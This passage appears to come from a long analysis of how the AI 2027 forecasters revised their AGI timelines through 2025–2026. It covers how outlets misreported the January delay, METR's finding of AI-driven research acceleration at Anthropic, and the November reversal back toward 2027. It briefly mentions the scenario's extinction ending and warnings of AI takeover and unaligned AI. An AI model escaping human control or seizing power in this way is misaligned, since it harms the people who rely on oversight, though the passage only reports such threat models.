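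Titotal posted the critique on Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and the argument went on for months. Some of it was about tone. In a discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, someone who had helped with AI 2027 objected to titotal's use of "bad" in a title. The dispute seems to have had little effect on the January news stories. The Independent and the business magazine Inc. both quoted Marcus's jibe about "science fiction mumbo jumbo", and neither mentioned titotal or the bug.

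### The medians move later

In its later record of the two men's forecasts, the AI Futures Project listed these medians for AGI:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to the timelines model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He had put a revised model on the website in early June without announcing it, and apologized when titotal noticed. Kokotajlo changed his forecast in August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had defended AI 2027 against Newman's bottleneck argument. In November, Lifland moved his forecast to 2035 after early results from the model the group was building.

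The 80,000 Hours film came out in the same month as Lifland's first revision, so millions of people were hearing about 2027 for the first time as the authors moved their forecasts further beyond it. The July and August revisions were easy to miss, and neither The Independent nor Inc. mentioned them in January.

Kokotajlo's post on X in November got more attention. He agreed that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and added, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". He wrote that they were now a bit longer still, and that he had started telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The subtitle of the launch post on Astral Codex Ten had suggested 2028 as an alternative, so a careful reader could work out that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about two years.

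The trade press covered the longer forecast as a change from 2027. Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why* told business readers that AI 2027 had predicted AGI could arrive in two years and that the "new consensus" was around 2030. There was no such consensus, because Lifland's median that month was 2035. According to the article, Marcus and other skeptics claimed victory, and some policy advisers called the original report fearmongering. Paul Roetzer, who runs the institute, thought the change simply showed how uncertain everyone was. He worried that companies would take the later date as permission to wait.

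### The title and the new paragraph

Each revision moved the authors' forecast further from the year in the title. The critic who accused them of staking their credibility on a single year had disliked the title from the start. The team had interviewed this critic for advice early in the project, but the critic didn't object to the title at the launch, expecting to be ignored. After learning that a complaint would probably have worked, the critic accepted that keeping quiet might have been a mistake.

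One defender argued that the year would not matter much. If AI had changed the world dramatically by the end of 2027, this person reasoned, nobody would care that the forecast was slightly early, and if AI still looked like an ordinary technology, "AI 2029" would have been just as embarrassing. Another said that people who think the danger is close should say so loudly, both to create urgency and so that others can hold them accountable. A third participant felt that the title fed the hype but couldn't quite explain why.

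The title "AI 2027" also affected what readers thought the forecast was. Lifland later told AXRP that it had made people focus on dates more than the team expected. Some fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. He still believed the title had moved many people in the right direction, towards thinking that AGI could come soon.

The team kept the title, but on 22 November it added the paragraph about its medians to the foreword, near the top of the page. The Guardian published its story more than six weeks later. Neither The Independent nor Inc. mentioned the paragraph.

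### The AI Futures Model

The group published its new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December. It covers the path from today's AI to the Automated Coder and then to superintelligence, and visitors to its website can change the inputs and see how the dates change. The model starts from METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The user decides how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder, and Lifland chose 125 years. The model then estimates when AI will reach that threshold, accounting for the growth of computing power and the research workforce, and for how much AI speeds up its own development.

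The AI Futures Model still allowed for an infinite task length, and the group pointed readers to a simple illustration. The quality of a person's work rises by 5 points for every hour spent on a task, while an AI starts 10 points ahead but gains only 4 points an hour. The person catches up after 10 hours, so the AI is better at tasks shorter than that. If the AI improves to 4.9 points an hour, the person needs 100 hours to catch up. At 5 points an hour, the person never does, so a modest improvement has made the AI better at tasks of every length.

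A physicist commenting on the announcement doubted that work improves in such straight lines, since extra computing time usually brings smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none. The physicist also thought that an AI able to do ten years of human work reliably would already be superhuman, so it would not need to handle infinitely long tasks. The authors had had much the same disagreement with titotal.

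The dates were later than in April mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The group had changed its reasoning about the future, and the later dates did not require evidence that AI progress had slowed. When one reader described the change for the Automated Coder as 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog that for him it was "more like from 2027 to 2029". He and Lifland preferred different inputs to the model.

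An investor who admired the group's model complained in the comments that even well-educated friends gave up on it because of the acronyms. The team replied that it had not aimed for as wide an audience as AI 2027 had reached. But AI 2027 had made its authors newsworthy, and reporters covered the technical model as though it were a sequel.

Two features of the website caused trouble. The site opened with Lifland's inputs because he was the first author, although a note beside the graphs identified them as his. It also displayed a median-parameter output, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date was 2034 for superintelligence with Lifland's inputs.

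Setting every parameter in a model to its median can produce a much earlier date than the median of the full forecast. For example, a project might have two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, and their median is 11. A long delay in either stage makes the whole project late, and a calculation that uses only the medians leaves out that possibility.

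Lifland's figures show the same effect. In January, his median for AGI was the start of 2035. He said this was a year and a half earlier than the model's median, which must therefore have been about the middle of 2036. Superintelligence comes after AGI, yet the front page showed it arriving in 2034. Lifland later told AXRP that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036. The year in the headlines was therefore not his median either, and certainly not Kokotajlo's.

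### From a "most likely" guess to the end of the world

The Guardian published its story on 6 January 2026, under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". It reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, but compared this guess with the model's 2034 output and treated the difference as Kokotajlo's change of mind. The headline also presented the revised timeline as one for the destruction of humanity, although the model only estimated when AI would reach certain abilities.

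Other outlets followed within a day. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, reported on 7 January that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, instead of 2027, and to reach superintelligence in 2034. It described extinction "by the mid-2030s" as one possible outcome of the original scenario, repeating the BBC's mistake of giving the date as the mid-2030s instead of mid-2030. eWeek called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" the same day, though it also reported his reminder that 2027 had never been a certainty.

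The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more accurate than its headline. It correctly described 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and presented extinction as only one of the outcomes. It quoted Kokotajlo's statement that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when AI 2027 came out, but still measured the delay from 2027. It also used his post to explain the December model, though he had written it in November.

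The Independent reported "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence in the same sentence. Three years after 2027 is 2030, so the two figures are inconsistent. The three-year figure probably came from the group's comparison of its new model with its old one, and 2034 from the website's display. The three-year figure better reflected how far the forecasts had moved. The phrase in the headline came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who disagreed with the timeline. He had said that AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody worked out how to make it safe.

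Inc. went much further. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, Sheridan (2026) first wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted "the end of the world would happen in April 2027", then claimed that he and his colleagues had announced that superintelligence would arrive by then and consequently destroy humanity.

The scenario has no such event in April 2027. Agent-3 automates coding in March, superintelligence arrives in December, and humanity goes extinct in mid-2030 in one of the two endings. Sheridan most likely combined the month of publication, April 2025, with the year in the title. Sheridan also wrote that Vance had urged the pope to provide leadership to avoid the outcomes in AI 2027. Vance had talked to Douthat about both the pope and the paper but had not connected them in that way.

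Sheridan probably worked from The Guardian's story or a rewrite of it. Inc. and The Independent both used the phrase "fully autonomous coding" and the quotation from Marcus, and Inc. and TechCentral.ie both mentioned Sam Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Guardian had put a headline about destruction on a story that gave a most likely year for automated coding. If someone drops "most likely" and applies the year to the headline, the story becomes a prediction that the world will end in 2027. Kokotajlo had never made that prediction, but Inc. told readers he was "going back on" it.

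The Daily Mirror ran a headline saying an AI expert had revealed "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", but the new model gave no date for that. The Washington Post also covered the longer forecasts.

### The authors' correction

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It warned readers not to assume that the news articles accurately represented its views, and sorted their mistakes by outlet:

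| Mistake, according to the authors | Outlets named |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | The Guardian, Inc., Daily Mirror |
| Comparing their old most likely year with the new model's median-parameter output | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing their old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median | The Washington Post |
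| Presenting the output from Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The complaint about confidence is clearly right for Inc., but less clearly so for The Guardian, which had used the words "most likely". That wording was accurate, since the most likely year can still have a low probability, as with the invented forecaster who gave 2027 an 18% chance. But many people would understand "most likely" to mean "probably", so the wording could still have misled readers.

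The criticism of The Independent was too harsh in one respect, because its article did distinguish Kokotajlo's own prediction of "around 2030" from the 2034 date it attributed to the group's model. The row on that mistake should also have included Inc., which wrote that "Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034" and so misattributed the forecast as plainly as any of the others.

### How long the delay really was

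The seven years between 2027 and 2034 measure a change of mind only if both dates are forecasts by the same person, of the same event and of the same kind. The group recorded enough about AGI to make this comparison for both men. Where it knew only the year of a forecast, it assumed the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the headlines had it | 2027, the most likely year | 2034, from Lifland's median inputs | 7 years |
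| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

The mid-year assumption could be off by six months either way, so Kokotajlo's forecast actually changed by about two to three years, and Lifland's by three to four.

Much of the remaining difference already existed when AI 2027 came out. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was then 2031, four years later than the scenario's date, so those four years did not reflect a change in anyone's forecast. Adding the roughly three and a half years by which Lifland later revised his forecast gives about seven and a half. This is slightly more than the gap in the headlines, partly because 2034 was a date for superintelligence rather than AGI.

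The Washington Post's other comparison, between 2027 and Kokotajlo's new median, was less misleading. Both dates were Kokotajlo's, but 2027 was his most likely year, not his earlier median, so the comparison overstated the delay by about one year.

Lifland told AXRP that his and Kokotajlo's most likely years were still around 2028 or 2029, only a year or two after the one in the scenario's title. Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The forecasters had become less sure that AGI would come very soon, but they had not ruled out 2027, the date newspapers described them as abandoning.

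Both men had brought their dates forward by decades before moving them back by a few years, which makes the recent changes look smaller still. Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, before he reached 2027 in late 2022. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2038 at the start of 2024. In January 2026 he forecast 2035, the same year he had forecast in mid-2024, while working on the scenario.

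### Whether the correction was fair

The group accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison between its old most likely year and the new output "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A reporter writing on 6 January would have had to search old posts or ask Lifland to find his April figure, because the group did not publish its table of AGI medians until three weeks later.

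Some of the group's own readers were confused too. In the comments on the model, one admirer who had read the announcement and followed the project closely called the main news "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and said they had lost some trust in the forecasters. Replying to another reader, Kokotajlo also started from 2027, describing his change as 2027 to 2029 without saying what kind of forecast he meant. The group acknowledged that people other than journalists had misunderstood how its views had changed.

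The mix-up between Lifland and Kokotajlo was partly a design problem. A note on the website identified whose inputs it used, and a reporter should have read it. But most people knew Kokotajlo as the face of the project, and many would assume the first date on the page was his. After the articles came out, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs. Lifland told AXRP that this made sense because Kokotajlo was more prominent. The change would prevent the same mistake, but it also meant the site displayed the earlier of the two men's forecasts.

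None of this excuses the claim about April 2027, which anyone could have checked against the dates in the scenario's chapter headings. The mistake about medians was much easier to make, and a table of old and new forecasts in the December announcement could have prevented most of it.

The correction seems to have had limited effect. The Independent's article carried no correction notice on 29 January, two days after the authors' post. It is unclear whether the other outlets changed their articles. A blogger had reposted Inc.'s article on 19 January, so a correction by Inc. would not have changed that copy. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034.

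## Shorter forecasts and their coverage, February to December 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already brought their forecasts forward twice in 2026 when Voss reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to 2034. In November they brought their forecasts forward again, by more than before, and concluded that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, the year in the scenario's title. Far fewer news reports have turned up about these changes than about the delay in January.

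### The February grades

On 12 February, about two weeks after the AI Futures Project corrected the newspapers, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grades for the scenario's 2025 chapters. They estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, averaged across very different results. In AI 2027, the best AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, compared with a real figure of 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies in the scenario reached that value.

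The 65% figure also depended on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the scenario's website. People who checked progress against that curve would have thought AI was well behind when it was roughly on schedule.

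Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the scenario's dates for the slower pace. The 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 became about 32, ending in December 2027. The 32 months from publication to superintelligence became about 49, ending in May 2029. They rounded these dates to late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

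AI was therefore progressing more slowly than in the scenario, but the grades still gave Kokotajlo a reason to shorten his forecast. His median for full coding automation was then 2029, while the adjusted calendar put it in mid-2028. A newspaper could accurately have reported either that progress was behind AI 2027 or that it was ahead of Kokotajlo's latest forecast. The grade rose to about 75% in a July note and to between 70% and 90% in August.

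### Two updates in spring and summer

On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) published the first shorter forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, the milestone they use for AGI, also moved earlier by about a year and a half. Subtracting that from the January figures gives roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

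The main reason was that METR's measurements showed the length of tasks AI can complete growing faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought. METR had improved its method, and results had come in for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo now cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast a little over six months earlier, because three-year tasks are about 1.6 doublings longer than one-year tasks.

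Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner than they did.

The next update made smaller changes. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". Assuming that companies went as fast as was technically feasible, their new medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about half a year earlier than in April, and Kokotajlo's was now eight months after the event happens in the story. Lifland still gave a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would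 not arrive until after October 2070.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had made larger changes to their method. They had never been sure how long a task an Automated Coder should be able to complete, so they added two other ways of estimating when one would arrive, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. He and his co-authors expected the growth to accelerate somewhat, which helps explain why his final median was earlier.

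The starting figure for this calculation was very uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4 in April.

### The 2034 date in October

Auton AI News published Voss's article on 12 October, eight weeks after the August update. Voss dated the change to January but presented 2034 as Kokotajlo's current estimate, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s. By then, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. He had not given 2034 as his date for AGI even in January.

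Voss also attributed Kokotajlo's supposed retreat to "practical scaling limits" and discussed shortages of energy and data centers, although the AI Futures Project had given a different main reason. Voss spent the rest of the article using the supposed retreat to introduce skeptics, citing a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. These doubts may be reasonable, but Kokotajlo had not come to share them.

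The scenario's website was also out of date. On 9 September its link to the AI Futures Project's "latest forecasts" still led to the January figures, although the project had published two updates since. A reporter who relied on the link would have missed the shorter forecasts, but the January figures did not give 2034 as Kokotajlo's date for AGI.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Much of the evidence for the November reversal came from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up its model development. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

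METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The fullest news account of the figures is a Chinese article, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), by the technology publication Xinzhiyuan on the news portal ifeng (凤凰网). It reported that the models had gained about 15 points a year until around October 2025 and about 29 a year since, 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

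Other ways of estimating how hard the test questions were gave increases of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Lorica added that the figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies, and that most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers.

METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more at the start. One researcher told METR that coding an idea and running the experiment used to take a day or two, and that AI had made this fast enough for more ideas to be worth trying. Another employee gave AI agents ten ideas at a time to build and test.

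Outsiders could check only part of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations.

### The reversal of 10 November

Five days later, the AI Futures Project announced that it now looked as if the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72, which gives a similar figure of 1.72. The same calculation gives only about 1.3 when it starts from METR's estimate of 1.4, which included other companies' models.

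The group then compared this speed-up with AI 2027. It used its model to roughly reproduce the scenario's course and found that progress there reached 1.7 times the historical pace in about April 2027. On that basis, the real world was five months ahead of the story. The scenario's website shows a higher speed-up, 4 in March 2027, because that figure covers only the discovery of better algorithms. The 1.7 covers the improvement of the models as a whole, which also depends on computing power and on training new models that use the discoveries.

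The speed-up was much larger than the authors had expected. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%, and the chance that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029 at only 50%. Now all the authors thought the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

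They used several methods to estimate the date of the SAR:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
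| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods aren't independent. They rely largely on METR's report and on figures from Anthropic and its staff, so a mistake in that evidence could affect several rows. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. They also couldn't determine why their earlier model had been so far off.

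They were more open about what they wanted people to do than in AI 2027. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on track to align an AI that could take over research.

### Objections to the new forecast

On 6 November, before the AI Futures Project changed its forecast, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings pointed to much earlier dates than the AI 2027 team's. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation. Cotra's argument started from the fact that progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on researchers' work.

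If work and chips matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so doubling progress without more chips takes four times as much work. Cotra estimated that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so they might need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff had informally reported working twelve times as fast.

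Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR, but then decided that these numbers were too large to believe. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI models. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

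OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher estimated that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implied the newer AI sped up researchers' work by a factor of only about 1.3, and overall progress by about 1.1. The comparison probably understates AI's total effect, since GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers, and the survey also covered a different company. But it makes the twelvefold figure, which came from emoji votes in Slack, look doubtful.

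Tadepalli also pointed out that METR had ruled out training as the main explanation but had not ruled out a large increase in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would give them more chips. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing power could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. This would reduce the share of the acceleration due to AI's work, although AI would still be partly why the company bought more chips. Outsiders can't tell how much METR allowed for this, because Anthropic redacted the basis for the 80% guess.

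Another objection applies more to the TED-AI forecast. METR studied AI that helps with AI research, and its findings don't show how quickly an excellent AI researcher would lead to AI that matches top experts in every field. People who expect AGI to be far off often think this step will be slow, because data from other fields is harder to collect. The AI Futures Project was less confident about TED-AI than about the SAR, but a 35–65% chance before 2028 still leaves very little time between the two.

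Tadepalli added that Google DeepMind had recently caught up on public tests, which would be surprising if stronger private models were giving Anthropic and OpenAI a growing lead. No reply from the AI Futures Project had turned up by early December. The November post did concede that employees might exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed less sharply. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, but "not so far under". He thought some people were overreacting and others were only now absorbing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

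### Who reported the reversal

General news organizations reported METR's evidence before the AI Futures Project used it. AP (2026) ran a story on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and a San Diego television station carried it. The comparison with AI 2027 also came before the authors' own update. On 9 November, a day before they published, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, told newsletter readers that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

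On 12 November, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 published the most detailed report of the reversal itself. Its headline said that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his position and that the superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year. Like the January stories, the headline relied on the appeal of a well-known forecaster changing his mind, but it named the right milestone.

The article also gave Kokotajlo's previous forecast for the same event, so readers could see how far he had moved. It included the condition about a deliberate slowdown and explained that the 80% was a guess and that the 1.7 had less public support than the test scores. It quoted Kokotajlo's post on X, in which he said he felt fear, sadness and anger. It left out the forecast for TED-AI.

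On 19 November the American defense publication Defense One ran *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), and Nextgov/FCW, which covers government technology, republished it. According to the article's headline, experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive "as soon as next year". Neither the headline nor the line below it mentioned Kokotajlo or AI 2027.

"Superintelligent" also overstates the AI Futures Project's main forecast, which was for an SAR. Even TED-AI need not be superintelligent in the group's sense. Tadepalli similarly summarized the new forecast as superintelligence in 2027. In November it was easier to confuse the milestones than the different kinds of date that reporters had confused in January.

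### Coverage of all the revisions

The table's last column comes from web and news searches and from the AI Futures Project's list of inaccurate January articles. Four of the news searches were specifically for the November reversal, but none were specifically for the February, April or August posts, so "none found" in those rows is weak evidence that nobody reported them.

| Date | Direction | Size | Outlets found |
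|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Later | Lifland's AGI median: 2031 to 2033 | None found |
| August 2025 | Later | Kokotajlo's AGI median: 2028 to end of 2029 | None found |
| November 2025 | Later | AGI medians: Kokotajlo, end of 2029 to about 2030; Lifland, 2033 to 2035 | Marketing AI Institute |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Slightly later for Kokotajlo, almost unchanged for Lifland | AGI medians: Kokotajlo, about 2030 to December 2030; Lifland, 2035 to January 2035 | The Guardian, Irish Examiner, The Independent, Inc., TechCentral.ie, eWeek, Daily Mirror, The Washington Post; Voss in October |
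| February 2026 | No new forecast | Progress graded at about 65% of the scenario's pace | None found |
| April 2026 | Earlier | Automated Coder medians: Kokotajlo, late 2029 to mid-2028; Lifland, early 2032 to mid-2030 | None found |
| August 2026 | Earlier | Automated Coder medians: Kokotajlo, mid-2028 to November 2027; Lifland, mid-2030 to January 2030 | None found |
| November 2026 | Earlier | SAR: Kokotajlo's median moved at least a year, from about the end of 2028 into 2027 | 凤凰网; newsletters by Mowshowitz and Tadepalli; Defense One and Nextgov/FCW on shorter forecasts in general |

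The January articles followed one of the smallest changes in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland had made most of their shift to later dates by November 2025, and the new model barely changed their median AGI dates. Reporters were responding to the model's launch and the year 2034 on its front page, not to the size of the change.

The direction of a revision doesn't explain its coverage well either. The revisions of July and August 2025 were also delays, and no coverage of them turned up. The Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian story quoted a risk expert, Malcolm Murray, who said many other people had been pushing their forecasts back, so the January delay fitted a wider trend. But the November reversal also fitted a trend, since the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12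 months.

A simple headline probably helped the January revision get coverage. eWeek could describe Kokotajlo as "backpedaling" from a story in which AI wipes out humanity, and readers could understand that without knowing what a median was. The April change was harder to explain because it concerned a technical milestone, the Automated Coder. But the lack of a simple headline can't be why the November reversal got less coverage. Its title was about as easy to turn into a headline as anything the group had written, and the Chinese article showed that the reversal could make a good news story.

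The forecasters' publicity may explain the sparse coverage in spring and summer. In April they said they were mostly working on their next scenario, and in August they opened by saying little had changed. The December model, by contrast, came with an interactive website. In November they made a dramatic announcement, which Kokotajlo promoted on X, but newspapers had already got the main news from METR's report five days earlier. An editor who had run the AP story might have seen little need for another about the forecasters' response to that report.

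Gaps in the search could also make the contrast look larger than it was. The January row is long partly because the AI Futures Project collected articles to complain about, and no such list is known for November. By early December, there had also been eleven months for the January articles to turn up, but less than four weeks for any about the reversal. The four searches returned nothing about the reversal from The Guardian, the Irish Examiner or eWeek, but news searches can miss articles, especially those behind a paywall. The Guardian's archive for the weeks after 10 November would be the best place to check, since several of the other January stories seem to have followed its January report.

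## Why it spread: the explanations compared

AI 2027 had found a large audience long before newspapers reported that its authors had changed their forecasts. Almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, and videos later took the story to millions more. Five explanations seem plausible, and each would lead us to expect something different from the dates:

| Explanation | What should have happened if it mattered most |
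|---|---|
| A concrete and frightening story | Retellings do well on channels with no ties to the authors, and better than those channels' other work |
| The authors' credentials and record | Attention follows news about the authors, and similar warnings from less qualified people get less of it |
| Existing networks | Attention starts at once among people who know the authors, then fades outside their circle |
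| Timing | Other warnings about AI spread in the same period, and interest grows as company leaders' forecasts get shorter |
| Endorsement by a powerful reader | Attention jumps after Vice President Vance's remark on 21 May 2025 |

The checks below are rough, because there are only a few dated audience figures and no daily count of visitors to the website.

### Vance's remark came too late

Vance's remark that he had read the paper was partly a result of the early attention it received. The AI Futures Project counted its visitors in April, about a month before he made the remark. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Vance, told Kokotajlo on Interesting Times that he had read the report when it first came out and had then spent about two hours "thinking a lot of pretty dark thoughts about the future". Vance was responding to that interview with Kokotajlo when he said he had read the paper.

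Vance's remark can't have prompted the most popular video either. 80,000 Hours released its film on 9 July after about nine weeks of work, so the team must have started in early May, roughly two weeks before his interview came out. The clip of him in the opening minute may still have persuaded some viewers to keep watching.

The same team's next long film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, offers some evidence of what an endorsement can do. Hank Green, a popular YouTuber, told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. 80,000 Hours noticed no effect on views, though it guessed that he had brought in subscribers. Green's request was more direct than Vance's passing mention of a paper he didn't name, though a YouTuber's praise may work differently from a vice president's attention.

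Vance's name became more useful later, when Axios and the 80,000 Hours podcast used it to show quickly that the scenario mattered.

### Friends, reviewers and newsletters

The launch looks much more like the work of a network. On the first day, 3 April, Alexander wrote to his readers and Patel released his interview. The New York Times and Vox covered the scenario the same day, and the conservative magazine City Journal followed on 10 April, according to the references in *AI Futures Project*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. In MIRI's response that month, Max Harms wrote that he had been "telling lots of people to read it".

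Some of the early enthusiasm was local. Somebody put a dancing anime girl in front of the website's statistics panel, and a San Francisco bar played the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog had shared the scenario with several people because it matched the commenter's own thinking over the previous two years.

Networks don't fully explain the spread, though, because the 80,000 Hours film reached far more people than the newsletter that promoted it. The newsletter had about 500,000 recipients, and many of the film's first viewers came from there. The share of people who clicked on the film when they saw it on YouTube rose over time. 80,000 Hours took this as a sign that strangers on YouTube liked the film even more than the newsletter readers did, but the team also kept improving the title and thumbnail, which could have raised the figure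 by itself.

Donors are also part of the network. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had funded 30 projects through a media program it started in 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. That money helps explain why there are so many videos about AI risk. But the figures cover AI safety content in general and aren't evidence that any of the money paid for videos about AI 2027.

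### Does a detailed story seem more likely?

Marcus had already compared AI 2027 to the experiment about Linda, the imaginary bank teller, in which added detail made a description seem more probable. But if AI has a 30% chance of automating AI research by some date, the chance that it does so and then escapes human control is at most 30%. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explained that people miss this because they often judge probability by resemblance. A combination of events can seem more probable than one of them alone because it better fits their picture of a person or situation.

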